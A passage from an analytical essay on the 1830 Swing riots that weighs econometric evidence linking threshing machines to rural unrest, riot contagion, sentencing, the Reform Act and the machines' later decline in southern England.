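This correction does not lower the total. If there were nine times as many machines and each caused a ninth as many riots, the machines would still have caused 3,800 riots. Something else must also be wrong with applying the estimate to the whole country. The estimate is imprecise, and the lower end of its usual 95 per cent range, about 3.2, would give a total of roughly 1,900. The machines may also have caused more riots in parishes where soil decided whether farmers bought them than elsewhere. Or soil may have affected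 riots in ways that did not involve the machines.

Heavy soil covers 52 per cent of the average parish. The two regressions imply that if it had covered every parish completely, England and Wales would have had about 26 per cent fewer recorded machines and about 34 per cent fewer riots. These percentages do not depend on how many machines the records missed, as long as the share missed was the same everywhere. They suggest that a given percentage change in machines led to a somewhat larger percentage change in riots, which is a large but believable effect.

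The missing machines distort the simpler comparisons too. Some parishes recorded as having no machines did have them, which probably raised the rate of 13.6 per cent, so the true contrast with 26.1 per cent may be greater than it appears. The regression estimate of 0.389 could be too high or too low. Caprettini and Voth argue that measurement error makes it too low. Random errors do have that effect, but if one advertisement stands for several machines in the same parish, 0.389 is their combined effect.

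### Whether soil worked through something else

The instrument is valid only if soil affected riots through threshing machines alone. Farm size and hired labour are the most obvious ways this condition could fail. Light land may have suited large grain farms that relied on day labourers, while wetter clay may have suited smaller farms or livestock, where family members and servants on yearly contracts did more of the work. If so, parishes on light soil would have had more people with reason to riot over wages, relief or winter unemployment, even without threshing machines.

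Caprettini and Voth find no link between heavy soil and the share of people working in agriculture. This is reassuring about the size of the farm workforce, but it does not show how many of them were hired labourers and how many worked their own land. Comparing parishes within the same county does not settle this either, because both soil and types of farm varied within counties. According to the 1844 dictionary they cite on clay, farming methods had improved faster on light soils than on clay, so the two kinds of land also differed in ways other than wheat growing.

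Caprettini and Voth's evidence on crops supports the same conclusion. They compared sales of wheat and oats in 174 market towns in the 1820s. Near parishes with only heavy soil, wheat sales were just 5 to 7 per cent lower relative to oats, but the same difference in soil was associated with about half as many threshing machines. Each town served dozens of parishes, so the market figures are a rough guide to what individual parishes grew. Still, such a small difference in crops is a weak explanation for such a large difference in machinery.

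Caprettini and Voth calculated that between 74 and 78 per cent of the link between soil and riots would have to come from something other than machines before the estimated effect of machines became statistically indistinguishable from zero. They think this unlikely. A smaller failure of the assumption would still change the size of the estimate. If half the link came from farm size, for example, the estimate would fall from 6.4 riots per recorded machine to 3.2.

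The first step of the argument, from soil to machines, is also less secure than the main results suggest. Researchers judge it by the F-statistic, which measures how well the instrument (soil) predicts the suspected cause (machines). They commonly want it to be above 10, and Caprettini and Voth report 17.7. That figure treats every parish as independent evidence, but neighbouring parishes often shared the same soil, newspapers and kind of farming. Their appendix gives larger standard errors that allow for this, which imply an F-statistic of between about 4 and 10. With the widest allowance, the estimate of 6.4 riots per machine has a 95 per cent range from about 0.4 to 12. The link between soil and riots remains strong under all these adjustments, so clay parishes clearly had fewer riots, but it is less certain that this was because they had fewer machines.

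The farm-size explanation could probably be tested, because Caprettini and Voth have made their data and code public. Another study of the riots, *The interaction of structural factors and diffusion in social unrest* (2020), uses parish occupations from the 1831 census, which counted farmers who employed labourers separately from those who did not. If soil still affected riots among parishes with similar numbers of hired labourers, the evidence that the machines caused riots would be considerably stronger. For now, the evidence supports the conclusion that threshing machines made riots more likely in the places that had them, but it does not give a reliable number of riots per machine.

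### Winter unemployment

If the machines caused riots by taking away winter work, parishes with machines should have had more unemployment than other parishes in winter but not in summer. Caprettini and Voth test this with several hundred parishes' answers to the royal commission on the Poor Laws, an official inquiry that began in 1832.

The published article misdescribes the result. It gives winter unemployment rates of 7.6 per cent with machines and 5.5 per cent without, but these figures are gaps between winter and summer unemployment. The average winter rate of 12.8 per cent suggests this, and the appendix confirms it. Caprettini and Voth write there that unemployment was 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer on average, and that the gap was about 2 points wider in parishes with a machine.

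The mistake overstates the machines' importance. A rise from 5.5 to 7.6 per cent would be an increase of more than a third, while adding two percentage points to a winter rate of nearly 13 per cent is an increase of about a sixth.

The seasonal pattern is still some of the best evidence in the study. Parishes with machines had almost exactly the same summer unemployment as other parishes, so they were not simply poorer or more crowded places where work was always scarce. Their extra unemployment came in the season when men used to thresh by hand. Wheat farming could produce part of this pattern by itself, because it needs many workers at harvest and fewer in the cold months. But the parishes answered the commission's questions after crowds had broken hundreds of machines and farmers had put others away, so the survey may understate the effect in 1830.

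### Rival explanations

Comparing parishes can help explain where people rioted, but not why the riots began in the late summer of 1830. Many of the machines had been in use for years by then, so bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium explain the timing better. They explain the location less well, because the news reached parishes with and without machines, and a poor harvest raised the price of bread for everyone. Caprettini and Voth looked for a local effect of the weather and found that parishes with an unusually wet spring had slightly fewer riots. However, their rainfall data come in squares about 55 kilometres wide, which is too coarse to show much about a single parish.

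Voth treats the machines as one cause among several. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), a research summary for general readers, he compares the riots to a wildfire. Someone will always throw a match, he says, but "the forest has to be dry". In this comparison, the machines helped dry out the forest, and the events of 1830 were the match.

Some historians put more weight on competition from Irish migrant workers. John Stevenson, a historian of popular disturbances in England, drew attention to this, and the economists Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth took it up in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015). On this view, cheap labour from Ireland held down wages and took work from local men, and threshing machines were only part of the grievance. Caprettini and Voth accept that Irish immigration put pressure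 on incomes, but they had too little data to control for it.

The soil comparison does not rule out Irish competition as an explanation. Farms that grew a lot of wheat needed extra hands at harvest, so the same parishes may have attracted both machines and migrants. But harvest migrants would have reduced what local families earned in summer, which would not explain why unemployment rose more in winter where there were threshing machines, or why crowds went from farm to farm breaking the machines. Irish competition more easily explains the demands for higher wages.

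The royal commission blamed the riots largely on the way parishes ran poor relief. It was hardly impartial, since it had been looking for faults in the Poor Laws, and its report led to much stricter relief. But events in the Weald support its view. Threshing machines were a minor issue in the district around Brede, yet after the people of Brede expelled their assistant overseer, almost every parish nearby rose within two weeks, so machines alone cannot explain the riots there.

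Caprettini and Voth could not control for discontent with poor relief either. Relief spending in 1803 showed no relationship with heavy soil in the 1,251 parishes for which they have figures, so differences in spending are unlikely to explain why clay parishes had fewer riots. But the figures are 27 years older than the riots, and people who hated their overseer in 1830 often objected to how he treated them as well as to how much he paid.

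Even where anger over poor relief led to riots, threshing machines could be part of the cause. When a machine took a thresher's winter work, he had to ask the overseer for relief, and the overseer might then humiliate him or give him too little.

Men returning from the wars with France may also have added to the unrest. Parishes with relatively few men in 1801, when many were away fighting, had more riots in 1830. Caprettini and Voth take this as a sign that former soldiers played a part. The number of men in 1801 is an indirect measure of this, since a parish could be short of men for other reasons, such as young men leaving to find work.

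Finally, riots spread from one place to the next. Caprettini and Voth estimate that a parish had about 0.2 fewer riots than an otherwise similar parish half as far from Elham, a large difference when the average was 0.3. Imitation can explain why a parish with no threshing machines rioted after its neighbours did, but the neighbours still needed a reason to start. If that reason was a machine, the second riot still counts in a parish-by-parish comparison as one that happened without a machine, although it might never have happened without the machine next door.

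## Conditions that turned lost work into violence

Some southern farmers had been using threshing machines for almost forty years by 1830, so the machines alone cannot explain why violence broke out then. Labourers had also attacked them before. Griffin (2009), in *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something After Swing*, describes a run of machine-breaking in north Essex in early 1829. That May, a fire destroyed a threshing machine at Lyminge, in the part of Kent where the riots began fifteen months later. Neither event started a wider movement. An explanation of 1830 has to separate the long-standing conditions that made lost winter work so hard to bear from the events that set off the riots and the contacts that spread them.

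### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are badly served by a firm, an organisation or a state can leave, which he called exit, or stay and protest, which he called voice. A labourer who lost his threshing work could look for a job in a town, or stay and press the farmer to give up the machine. Caprettini and Voth reasoned that threshing machines should have led to fewer riots where labourers could leave more easily.

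To test this, they measured the distance from each parish to the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres, including Manchester, Leeds, Birmingham, Norwich and London, and divided the parishes into a nearer and a farther half. In both halves, parishes with more recorded machines had more riots, but each extra machine was associated with only about a third as many extra riots in the nearer half as in the farther half. The difference is too large to attribute to chance.

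It is less clear that the link between machines and riots was weaker near manufacturing centres because men could leave for work in town. The dividing line between nearer and farther places was about 74 kilometres, at least two days' walk, so a man in the nearer half might still have had to leave home for good to work in a town. Norwich counts as a manufacturing centre, although Griffin describes East Anglia's weaving trade as in long-term decline. London counts too, so the nearer half includes much of west Kent and part of the Weald, where people rioted over wages and poor relief in places with few machines. Those riots would weaken the link in the nearer half even if nobody had moved to a town.

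Farmers near the northern towns also had a different reason to buy machines. Towns and ports had already drawn away many of the men who might have threshed by hand, so a machine there put fewer people out of work. Other jobs still made the difference, but men had taken them before the machines arrived rather than after being displaced.

Settlement rules may have discouraged labourers from leaving, because a man who lost his job in a town could claim relief only from his own parish. The threshing machine had also taken only his winter work, but he could still expect to be hired for haymaking and harvest, which gave him a reason to stay near farmers who knew him. This explanation is plausible, but Caprettini and Voth's comparison of parishes by their distance from a town cannot show how many people the rules kept at home, because the rules applied in every parish.

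### Enclosure, poor relief and legal protest

A family that could keep a cow on the common had something to live on when threshing work stopped. Caprettini and Voth therefore expected machines to cause more unrest where enclosure had taken away common land. They split about 6,700 parishes by how much land had been enclosed before 1820, and found a markedly stronger link between machines and riots in the more enclosed half.

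The measure of enclosure is crude. Caprettini and Voth explain in their appendix that their figures cover whole registration districts, so every parish in a district has the same value. They had to use the pace of enclosure in each county to estimate how much of it came before the machines. The average is below 3 per cent of land, so a parish could fall into the "high" half with very little enclosure.

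Toke Aidt and Gabriel Leon-Ablan, in *The interaction of structural factors and diffusion in social unrest*, asked more simply whether enclosed parishes had more riots. They found no association, contrary to what the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond had suggested early in the twentieth century. But riots spread more readily into enclosed parishes from their neighbours. The two studies measure enclosure differently, but both results fit the idea that enclosure strengthened other causes of unrest without starting riots by itself.

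The evidence on poor relief is thinner. Caprettini and Voth divide parishes by their distance from manufacturing centres and by enclosure, but not by the generosity of relief. They had relief figures for only 1,251 parishes. About 66 of these would have had a recorded machine if machines were as common there as elsewhere. High spending per head is also an ambiguous sign of generosity, since a parish might spend heavily because many of its people were destitute.

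In the American Economic Association's summary of the article, Voth nevertheless argues that unrest becomes much more likely if governments do not support the people who lose their jobs. A local study by Adrian Randall and Edwina Newman, which Griffin cites, gives him some support. They argue that early increases in wages and relief helped to moderate the protests in north-west Wiltshire. But Aidt and Leon-Ablan find more riots in parishes with more valuable property, which could best afford to help. They suggest that inequality may have angered labourers there, or that people rioted because they expected a rich parish to give way.

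These comparisons are suggestive at best. Caprettini and Voth used clay soil to estimate the effect of machines nationwide, but it predicts machines too poorly within the smaller groups. The F-statistic, which should be above 10, falls to 2.3 near manufacturing centres and 2.6 in the more enclosed parishes. Caprettini and Voth therefore had to rely on ordinary regression, which cannot rule out that the two halves differed in farm size, wages or some other respect. Newspapers may also have advertised a larger share of the machines in one half, which would change the number of riots per recorded machine.

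Labourers had few legal ways to be heard. Almost none could vote, and the ratepayers who ran the parish were often the farmers who employed them. This was equally true in the many parishes that stayed quiet, so it cannot by itself explain the riots. The silk weavers of Spitalfields had more access to Parliament, but they used violence as well as legal protest. They petitioned Parliament and marched there with their employers in 1689 and 1697, and in 1697 they also attacked the houses of prominent merchants.

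### Why the riots came in 1830

Poor harvests from 1828 to 1830 raised the price of bread and left less corn to thresh, so labourers had less winter work. In *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, Aidt, Leon and Satchell (2021) attribute the labourers' worsening poverty to two causes, the failed harvest of 1829 and the threshing machine. The spring and summer of 1830 were unusually wet.

By late August the harvest was coming in and labourers could see another hard winter ahead. The timing of the riots fits with fear of that winter, since they gathered pace in October, peaked in late November and had largely ended by February. Aidt and colleagues argue that the riots stopped partly because spring was approaching, when arable farms needed more workers.

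This kind of violence did not require high bread prices. When crowds broke threshing machines in East Anglia in 1822, food was much cheaper than during the riots of 1816, but work was harder to find, and wages and relief were lower. These cuts continued through the 1820s, and labourers in one district of Suffolk told a local newspaper that they were "ready ripened for a revolt". Low wages and meagre relief had lasted for years, so they better explain why so many people were ready to riot than why the riots began in August 1830.

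King George IV died in June 1830, revolution broke out in Paris in July, and a general election left the Duke of Wellington's government weak as demands for parliamentary reform grew. A revolution in Belgium followed on 25 August. Griffin dates the first attack in Kent to the day before, so news from Belgium could have encouraged only later rioters.

Political agitation is easiest to find in places where the crowds had broader demands than the men around Elham, where the riots began. At Maidstone, where wages were the main issue, protesters displayed the French tricolour and made radical speeches. The protests at Battle followed a lecture by William Cobbett, the best-known radical journalist of the time. In Hampshire's Dever Valley, a "Musical and Radical Society" helped keep the protests going after they had ended elsewhere in the county.

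It is impossible to say how much each of these events contributed, because they reached the whole country within a few months of one another and no group of parishes had the bad harvests without the political crisis. Labourers in Essex had already broken machines in 1829, without any revolution to inspire them. This is some evidence that political news affected how far the unrest spread more than whether anyone attacked a machine.

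Historians disagree about why the riots started in Kent. Aidt and colleagues point out that the county was no worse off than other corn-growing counties in the south-east, and think the riots probably started there by coincidence.

### How riots spread between parishes

Neighbouring parishes often rioted within days of each other. They might have been copying one another, or they might have shared the same soil, machines and low wages. Aidt and colleagues separated these explanations by following 10,335 English parishes week by week, from 28 June 1830 to 3 April 1831. Their data include 2,818 riots, a figure that again covers every kind of Swing incident.

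In simplified form, their equation for each parish is:

riots this week = parish effect + week effect + *β* × nearby riots last week + *λ* × own riots last week + error

"Nearby" means within 10 kilometres, about as far as most labourers usually travelled. The parish effect accounts for anything that stayed the same over the 40 weeks, such as soil or enclosure. The week effect accounts for anything that affected the whole country at once, such as news from Paris. The coefficient *β* therefore shows whether a parish had more riots than usual after riots nearby.

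Aidt and colleagues estimate *β* at 0.0029. The average parish had 0.0054 riots a week, so one riot nearby raised the expected number by more than half. An average parish had 34 neighbours, so a riot in one would have led to about 0.0029 × 34 ≈ 0.10 riots around it the following week. Including the further riots that these set off, the total rises to only 0.13.

Those are averages over 40 weeks, most of them quiet. In the middle weeks of the unrest, a riot could lead to about 1.7 others nearby within a week. Unrest grows rapidly when each riot causes more than one other, which helps to explain the surge in November. However, the 1.7 figure comes from a version of the analysis that only records whether a parish had any riot nearby. So it applies to a riot in a district that had been calm, and by late November many districts had already had several.

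Some crowds, including the groups from Maidstone, carried the unrest into the next parish themselves, but the court records name more than 1,600 different people, too many for a few roaming bands. A wage cut across a whole district could also look like imitation if it provoked parishes one after another. Aidt and colleagues allowed each parish's usual level of unrest to change every ten weeks, and their estimate stayed the same, though this would not remove the effect of a shock that lasted only a week or two.

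Aidt and Leon-Ablan's other study gives a much larger estimate of contagion. They compared the total number of riots in each parish and calculated that one additional riot led to 3.15 more elsewhere, or 4.15 in all. The calculation adds up a chain. If each riot causes *b* others, and each of those causes *b* more, the total is

1 + *b* + *b*² + … = 1/(1 − *b*)

A total of 4.15 implies that *b* is about 0.76. Aidt, Leon and Satchell (2017) had estimated the total at 2.65 in an earlier working paper. The weekly estimate is more trustworthy because it removes fixed differences between parishes. When researchers compare only totals, a grievance that neighbouring parishes shared can look like contagion if the data omit it.

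The weekly data also suggest that the news travelled partly through fairs. Parishes near a fair had more riots the week after it, mainly if there had been riots close to the fair. People at the Norwich fair on 27 November seem to have heard that local authorities were making concessions, and two days later several parishes around the city rioted.

Aidt and colleagues found that parishes near a coach stop or a town with a newspaper did not react detectably more strongly to riots within 10 kilometres. People would have heard about those riots from their neighbours anyway. Coaches and newspapers were more useful for news from further away, which this test does not measure, so the result does not show that they were unimportant.

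Arrests reduced the number of riots in the same parish the following week but had no clear effect on neighbouring parishes. This seems to conflict with Griffin's view that the four-day sentences given to the Elham men encouraged labourers elsewhere. But an arrest is different from a sentence, and news of one remarkable trial could have travelled widely even if people took little notice of ordinary arrests.

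Local organisers probably helped riots spread once labourers elsewhere had begun them. Riots spread more easily into parishes that sent petitions to Parliament between 1828 and 1831 about slavery, Catholic rights or parliamentary reform. Aidt and colleagues treat these petitions as a sign that a parish had people used to organising others. The measure is imperfect, since some petitions came after the riots and larger parishes sent more of them. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found that parishes with more craftsmen, traders and professionals were also more likely to follow their neighbours in rioting, but no more likely to riot when the surrounding area was calm.

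### What made it possible to act together

Anger over lost work leads to a riot only if enough people are willing to take the risk together. In Caprettini and Voth's main regression, a parish twice as densely populated as another had about 0.07 more riots, when the average was 0.31. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found no clear effect of population once they accounted for occupations, but parishes with more farming families had more riots. This suggests that the number of people doing the same kind of work mattered, as well as how many lived close together.

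Labourers in a village often worked for the same few farmers and knew what their neighbours earned. When a farmer brought in a machine, all the men who usually threshed for him had the same complaint against him, and they could find one another without a union. Griffin shows that many of the crowds grew out of existing groups, including work gangs, and recruited other men or pressed them into joining.

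Threshing machines were also unusually easy targets. They were large and noisy, neighbours knew who owned or had hired them, and a few men with hand tools could wreck one. Magistrates could do little to protect them without volunteers, and many of the people they asked sympathised with the rioters and refused.

Each parish had only a few threshing machines, and Aidt and colleagues think the riots ended partly because crowds ran out of targets. Actions that needed fewer people spread more easily. Nearby incidents had about twice as much influence on small acts, such as arson and threatening letters, as on large ones, such as machine-breaking and wage riots. Machine-breaking could also spread only to places that had threshing machines.

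### How strong is the evidence for each condition?

The table below grades six conditions that may have helped turn lost work into violence. "Strong" means different kinds of evidence agree and other explanations are hard to sustain. "Moderate" means the evidence clearly favors one explanation but a serious alternative remains, and "weak" means the condition is plausible but nobody has tested it well. No single condition is necessary for a riot of some kind. For example, people in the Weald rioted even though the area had few threshing machines, but their protests were mostly not targeted resistance to the machines.

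| Condition | Evidence from 1830 | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated income loss | Parishes with machines had more riots and a larger rise in unemployment in winter, but not in summer | Strong that it contributed; weak on how much |
| No exit | Machines went with about three times as many extra riots far from manufacturing centres, but the two groups of parishes differed in other ways | Moderate for nearby jobs; weak for settlement rules |
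| Weak support | Relief figures cover too few parishes for a good test; the link with enclosure rests on district averages | Weak |
| No legal voice | Labourers lacked the vote in quiet parishes as well as riotous ones, and riots spread more easily into parishes that sent petitions | Weak |
| A reachable target | Crowds broke machines where they could find them, often turned to other targets where they could not, and ran short of machines as the riots went on | Moderate |
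| A shared trigger | Riots clearly set off others nearby, but the harvests and the political crisis came too close together to separate | Strong for local spread; weak for any one national event |

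## Punishment, concessions and the later use of threshing machines

In the autumn of 1830, labourers won higher wages and got farmers to give up threshing machines, and some magistrates urged farmers to make these concessions. The government then sent in troops and judges, and by mid-January courts had sentenced more than 200 people to death. Labourers soon lost the higher wages, but threshing machines were slow to return to the south. Historians have credited this to the riots, although many southern farmers may have had too little to gain from the machines.

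### Concessions in the autumn

The court in east Kent that gave the first machine-breakers four days in gaol was unusually mild, but many local authorities were reluctant to punish anyone. Magistrates had to go on living among the people they sentenced. According to The Peel Web, a website on British history, this divided their loyalties and helps to explain why courts acquitted so many of the accused. Magistrates also had few men to call on. Robert Peel had founded London's police the year before, but the new force did little or nothing about the riots.

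Some magistrates sided with the labourers against the machines. In November 1830 the magistrates of Gallow hundred, a district of Norfolk, signed a printed notice promising to use their influence to persuade farmers to stop using threshing machines and dismantle them. Others tried to keep crowds from forming. Hampshire History's *The Swing Riots* describes how two magistrates and the county's high sheriff asked farmers to keep their labourers away from a meeting in the churchyard at Steep. Neither that meeting nor another planned for the market square at Petersfield took place.

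Concessions seem to have calmed north-west Wiltshire, but around Norwich more riots followed the news of them, so their overall effect on the countryside is unclear. Labourers who had already protested had less reason to continue after a concession, but their neighbours had more reason to start.

Giving up a threshing machine often cost a farmer less than raising wages. He lost only the savings from the machine, which were small where labour was cheap, while higher wages cost him money every week. This may be why farmers withdrew the wage increases first.

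### Troops, judges and sentences

Lord Grey's Whig government replaced the Duke of Wellington's Tories in November. Randall finds it ironic that the Whigs, who favoured parliamentary reform, treated the rioters much more harshly than the Tories had. He argues that their support for reform won them the public backing to do so. Lord Melbourne, the new Home Secretary, told magistrates in a circular that machines were "as much entitled to the protection of the Law" as other property.

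The Malicious Injuries to Property Act of 1827 already covered threshing machines by name. It made destroying one a felony, punishable by up to seven years' transportation or two years in prison. Other things the crowds did carried the death penalty, including burning a barn or a corn stack, riotously destroying a factory or its machinery, and robbery. Robbery could cover taking money from a frightened farmer, so men who broke a threshing machine and then demanded £2 for their work risked being hanged for taking the money.

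The government set up special commissions, courts in which senior judges tried the rioters without waiting for the next ordinary sitting. They sat in Berkshire, Buckinghamshire, Dorset, Hampshire and Wiltshire between 18 December 1830 and 14 January 1831, and heard 992 cases. Hungerford Virtual Museum's *Berkshire to Botany Bay* describes cavalry with drawn sabres escorting prisoners from Newbury to Reading, while women pushed through the crowd to say goodbye to their husbands. Mr Justice Alderson, one of the judges in Berkshire, said "You will see your friends and relations no more", as quoted in Tasmanian Family History Society's *Swing Rioters Beneath the Southern Cross*.

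Hobsbawm and Rudé counted 1,976 trials in all the courts, including the special commissions. Judges passed 252 death sentences, but the Crown commuted 233 of them, mostly to transportation. The table gives the final outcomes.

| Outcome | People | Share of those tried |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 19 | 1% |
| Transportation | 505 | 26% |
| Prison | 644 | 33% |
| Fine or whipping | 8 | under 1% |
| Acquittal, or release on a promise to keep the peace | 800 | 40% |

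Not everyone sentenced to transportation sailed. An encyclopedia entry, *Swing riots*, puts the number who did at 481. The Tasmanian Family History Society counts 484, of whom 336 went to Van Diemen's Land, now Tasmania, and 148 to New South Wales. Thirty-two of them died in custody or while serving a sentence. Randall gives a figure of 447.

Punishment varied a great deal between courts. The special commissions transported 359 of their 992 defendants, or 36 per cent. Based on subtraction from Hobsbawm and Rudé's totals, all other courts transported about 146 out of 984, or 15 per cent. But the other courts' death sentences were more likely to be carried out. They passed roughly 25, and 14 people were hanged, compared with only five after the special commissions' 227 death sentences. Most of the executions were for arson, and ordinary courts tried many of the arsonists. One was Richard Knockolds,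 a weaver who burned grain stacks at Swanton Abbott in Norfolk in January 1831 and was hanged outside Norwich Castle that April.

Horn (2005) writes in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* that nine of the 19 people hanged were executed for machine-breaking. That figure is hard to reconcile with the number of arsonists among the 19, or with the law, which did not allow the death penalty for breaking a threshing machine.

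The trials came too late to end the riots, since most of the open gatherings were over by early December. Historians disagree about why the riots ended. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, credit troops with suppressing violence that had overwhelmed the local militia. The Peel Web suggests that the riots probably ended on their own, little affected by government or local action. Aidt and colleagues' finding that arrests had a clear effect only in the same parish supports a position between these two. The sentences did not immediately stop arson either, as Knockolds lit his fires in the month that the special commissions finished their work. Hobsbawm and Rudé thought the sentences did slower damage, because the transportations demoralised rural workers.

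### The Reform Act and the Poor Law

Few rioters asked for parliamentary reform, but Aidt and Franck argue they helped to bring it about. Until 1832 at most 3 per cent of the English population could vote. Manchester, Leeds and Birmingham had no members of Parliament of their own, while landowners or the government controlled many tiny boroughs. In March 1831 a bill to change this passed the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301. Grey called an election, which became in effect a referendum on reform. The Whigs and their Radical allies won an average of 56.6 per cent of the seats in a constituency, up from 42.9 per cent in 1830.

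The theory behind the study comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. A ruling class that fears revolution can offer the poor money, but it can take the money back once the danger has passed. The right to vote is harder to take back, so extending it is a more believable promise. If the theory is right, people who saw the riots up close should have become keener on reform, because riots make the danger visible.

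Aidt and Franck tested this in the 244 English constituencies. They mapped 2,818 Swing incidents and counted those within 10 kilometres of each constituency, which came to 9.5 on average. In simplified form, their main regression is:

Whig share in 1831 = *α* + effect of Whig share in 1826 + *β* × riots within 10 km + other controls + error

They estimate that each nearby riot raised the Whig share by about half a percentage point (*β* = 0.47, standard error 0.18). Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away had no clear effect. Nor were the riots associated with the Whig share in the 1830 election, which took place before most of them. This makes it less likely that the riots just happened to occur in places that already leaned Whig.

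Aidt and Franck conclude that the riots explain about half of the Whigs' gain, but their own figures give a smaller share. They attribute 5.2 of the 13.7 points gained to the riots, which is 38 per cent. Multiplying their figure of 0.47 points per riot by the average of 9.5 riots gives 4.5 points, or about a third of the gain.

Aidt and Franck's other methods produce larger effects. When they matched constituencies that had more than one nearby riot with similar ones that had one or none, the riots appeared to raise the Whig share by about 14 points. They also used an instrumental variable, the walking time from Sevenoaks in Kent, where their data place the first incidents on 3 August 1830. This gives an effect of 2.5 points per riot, or about 24 points for the average constituency. That is much more than the Whigs gained, which would imply that they would have lost ground without the riots.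 Walking time from Sevenoaks also depends heavily on how far north and west a place lies, and the instrument weakens when Aidt and Franck control for latitude and longitude, with the F-statistic dropping from 15.2 to 2.8.

Saiegh (2024) argues in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* that the ordinary and instrumental-variable estimates differ because Aidt and Franck ignored non-linear effects and differences between constituencies. He rejects the claims that the riots were key to passing the bill and that fear of revolution drove people to vote Whig. The ordinary regression still suggests that nearby riots were associated with a modest shift towards the Whigs, though it does not show why voters shifted.

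Parliamentary reform also took more than an election victory. The Whig leaders had favoured it long before the riots. The House of Lords rejected the bill in 1831 and accepted it the next year only after more unrest, this time in the towns, and after the king had promised to create new peers if necessary. The act raised the electorate to between 4 and 6 per cent of the population. It gave the vote to owners and tenants of fairly valuable property, but farm labourers still could not vote.

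The riots affected labourers' lives more directly through the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834, which grouped parishes into unions and aimed to stop able-bodied people from receiving relief unless they entered a workhouse. A man who lost his winter work after 1834 could expect more difficulty getting relief than in 1830. The royal commission behind the act had investigated the causes of the riots. According to Aidt and Franck, it attributed 300 of 410 cases to low wages and unemployment and the other 110 to agitators or beer shops. The commissioners nevertheless concentrated on the faults of poor relief. Whigs and Tories already agreed that the Poor Laws needed reform, so the riots probably just made it more urgent.

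### What happened to the machines

Hobsbawm thought that the farm labourers, despite their weakness, had been the most successful machine-breakers. He believed they probably destroyed most of the threshing machines in the affected areas, and that the machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". He could not say how much of this was due to the labourers and how much to employers who also disliked the machines.

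Hobsbawm's essay gives no count of machines after 1830. Horn repeats the claim and adds that the machines did not return to most of southern England for at least a generation, but Hobsbawm is one of his sources. Horn also writes that the labourers destroyed "thousands" of threshing machines, while the fullest count records 539 attacks.

In the abstract of a discussion paper first issued in 2017, Caprettini and Voth reported that the adoption of technology and the rate of patenting slowed for decades in areas affected by the riots. According to their 2018 draft, parishes at the average distance from an attack on a threshing machine, about 13.6 kilometres, later had more machines and more inventors who took out patents than parishes where an attack took place. The difference was about 22 per cent of the mean for machines and about 31 per cent for inventors. Caprettini and Voth left both results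 out of the article they published in 2020. They may have cut them for length, since the article ran to 16 pages and the discussion paper to 70.

A difference of 22 per cent is much smaller than Hobsbawm's account suggests. If the average were ten recorded machines for every hundred parishes, attacked parishes would have had about two fewer per hundred than parishes 13.6 kilometres away. But the comparison could miss much of the effect. A farmer 13 kilometres from a riot had certainly heard about it and may have given up his own machine. If farmers across the south did the same, machines became rarer across the region, and comparing southern parishes with one another would not capture that shared decline.

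Parishes where crowds broke threshing machines ended up with fewer of them than neighbouring parishes. This is more striking because the attacked parishes probably started with more, since crowds could break machines only where there were some.

The result for patents is harder to interpret. Most attacks were in the rural south and east, while industry was growing fastest in the Midlands and the north, so places far from an attack may have gained inventors for reasons unrelated to the riots. Threshing machines are a poor example of violence halting invention, because patents for them had stopped 12 years before the riots.

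### Why farmers might have given them up

The simplest explanation for the missing machines, that crowds had destroyed them, accounts for a shortage in the first few years but not one that lasted for decades. A farmer who lost an expensive machine in 1830 might not have had the money for another, but over time he could save for a new one or hire a portable one. His neighbours' surviving machines would have been unaffected.

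Fear could have lasted longer, because arson continued in some districts for years and one man could set a fire at night without a crowd. A farmer stood to lose his barn and the year's corn as well as his machine. If fear was the main reason farmers avoided threshing machines, those who lived near fires should have avoided them even where nobody had ever broken one.

Other farmers gave up their machines by agreement, under pressure but without much regret. Those who left machines outside for the crowds to destroy had evidently decided they could manage without them. Going back to the flail also suited other ratepayers, who would have fewer men to support. William Cobbett took up this argument, though in 1816 he had told the Luddites that there could be no solid objection to machinery. By July 1831, Griffin recounts, he was arguing that threshing machines were not profitable, and that parishes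 would do better to have their own labourers thresh than to keep them half-fed at useless work.

Cobbett's view of the profits agrees with Macdonald's, and with Collins's evidence that farmers adopted the machine fastest where labour was expensive. If cheap labour was the main reason machines were scarce, they should also have been scarce in low-wage districts without riots, and should have become common once labour cost more.

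These explanations are easier to assess together than separately. Let *g* be what a machine saves a farmer in a year, *p* the yearly chance that someone attacks his farm because of it, and *L* what he would lose in an attack. Leaving aside the cost of buying the machine, it is worth using only if

*g* > *pL*

In an invented example, a southern farmer saves £10 a year by using a threshing machine and would lose £500 if someone burned his barn and stacks. He would give up the machine if the risk of fire exceeded 2 per cent a year. A northern farmer who saved £40 and faced the same loss would keep his until the risk passed 8 per cent. Low wages and fear can therefore both help explain why farmers gave up the machines, since a machine saved less where wages were low, and a smaller threat was enough to make a farmer put it away.

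This is the most plausible account of what happened in the south, and it fits Hobsbawm's uncertainty about whether to credit the labourers or their employers. But nobody has measured *p*, so the share of the decline due to fear remains unknown.

### Riot and repression in the same places

Caprettini and Voth's draft measures how far each parish was from an attack. It cannot separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the punishment that followed, because soldiers, arrests and transportation were concentrated in the same districts. A farmer there had seen what a crowd could do to his property and had also seen the government send his neighbours to Australia for it.

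The riots and the sentences could have had opposite effects. Riots would make a farmer more worried about owning a machine, while harsh sentences might reassure him that nobody would dare to break another. If the attacks alone would have reduced the number of machines by 30 per cent, and the sentences then restored 8 points, the net reduction would be 22 per cent. It would also be 22 per cent if the attacks had caused all of it and the sentences had no effect, or if the attacks had caused a loss of 10 points and bitterness over the sentences had led to fires that caused another 12. Data on distance from an attack would fit all three cases equally well.

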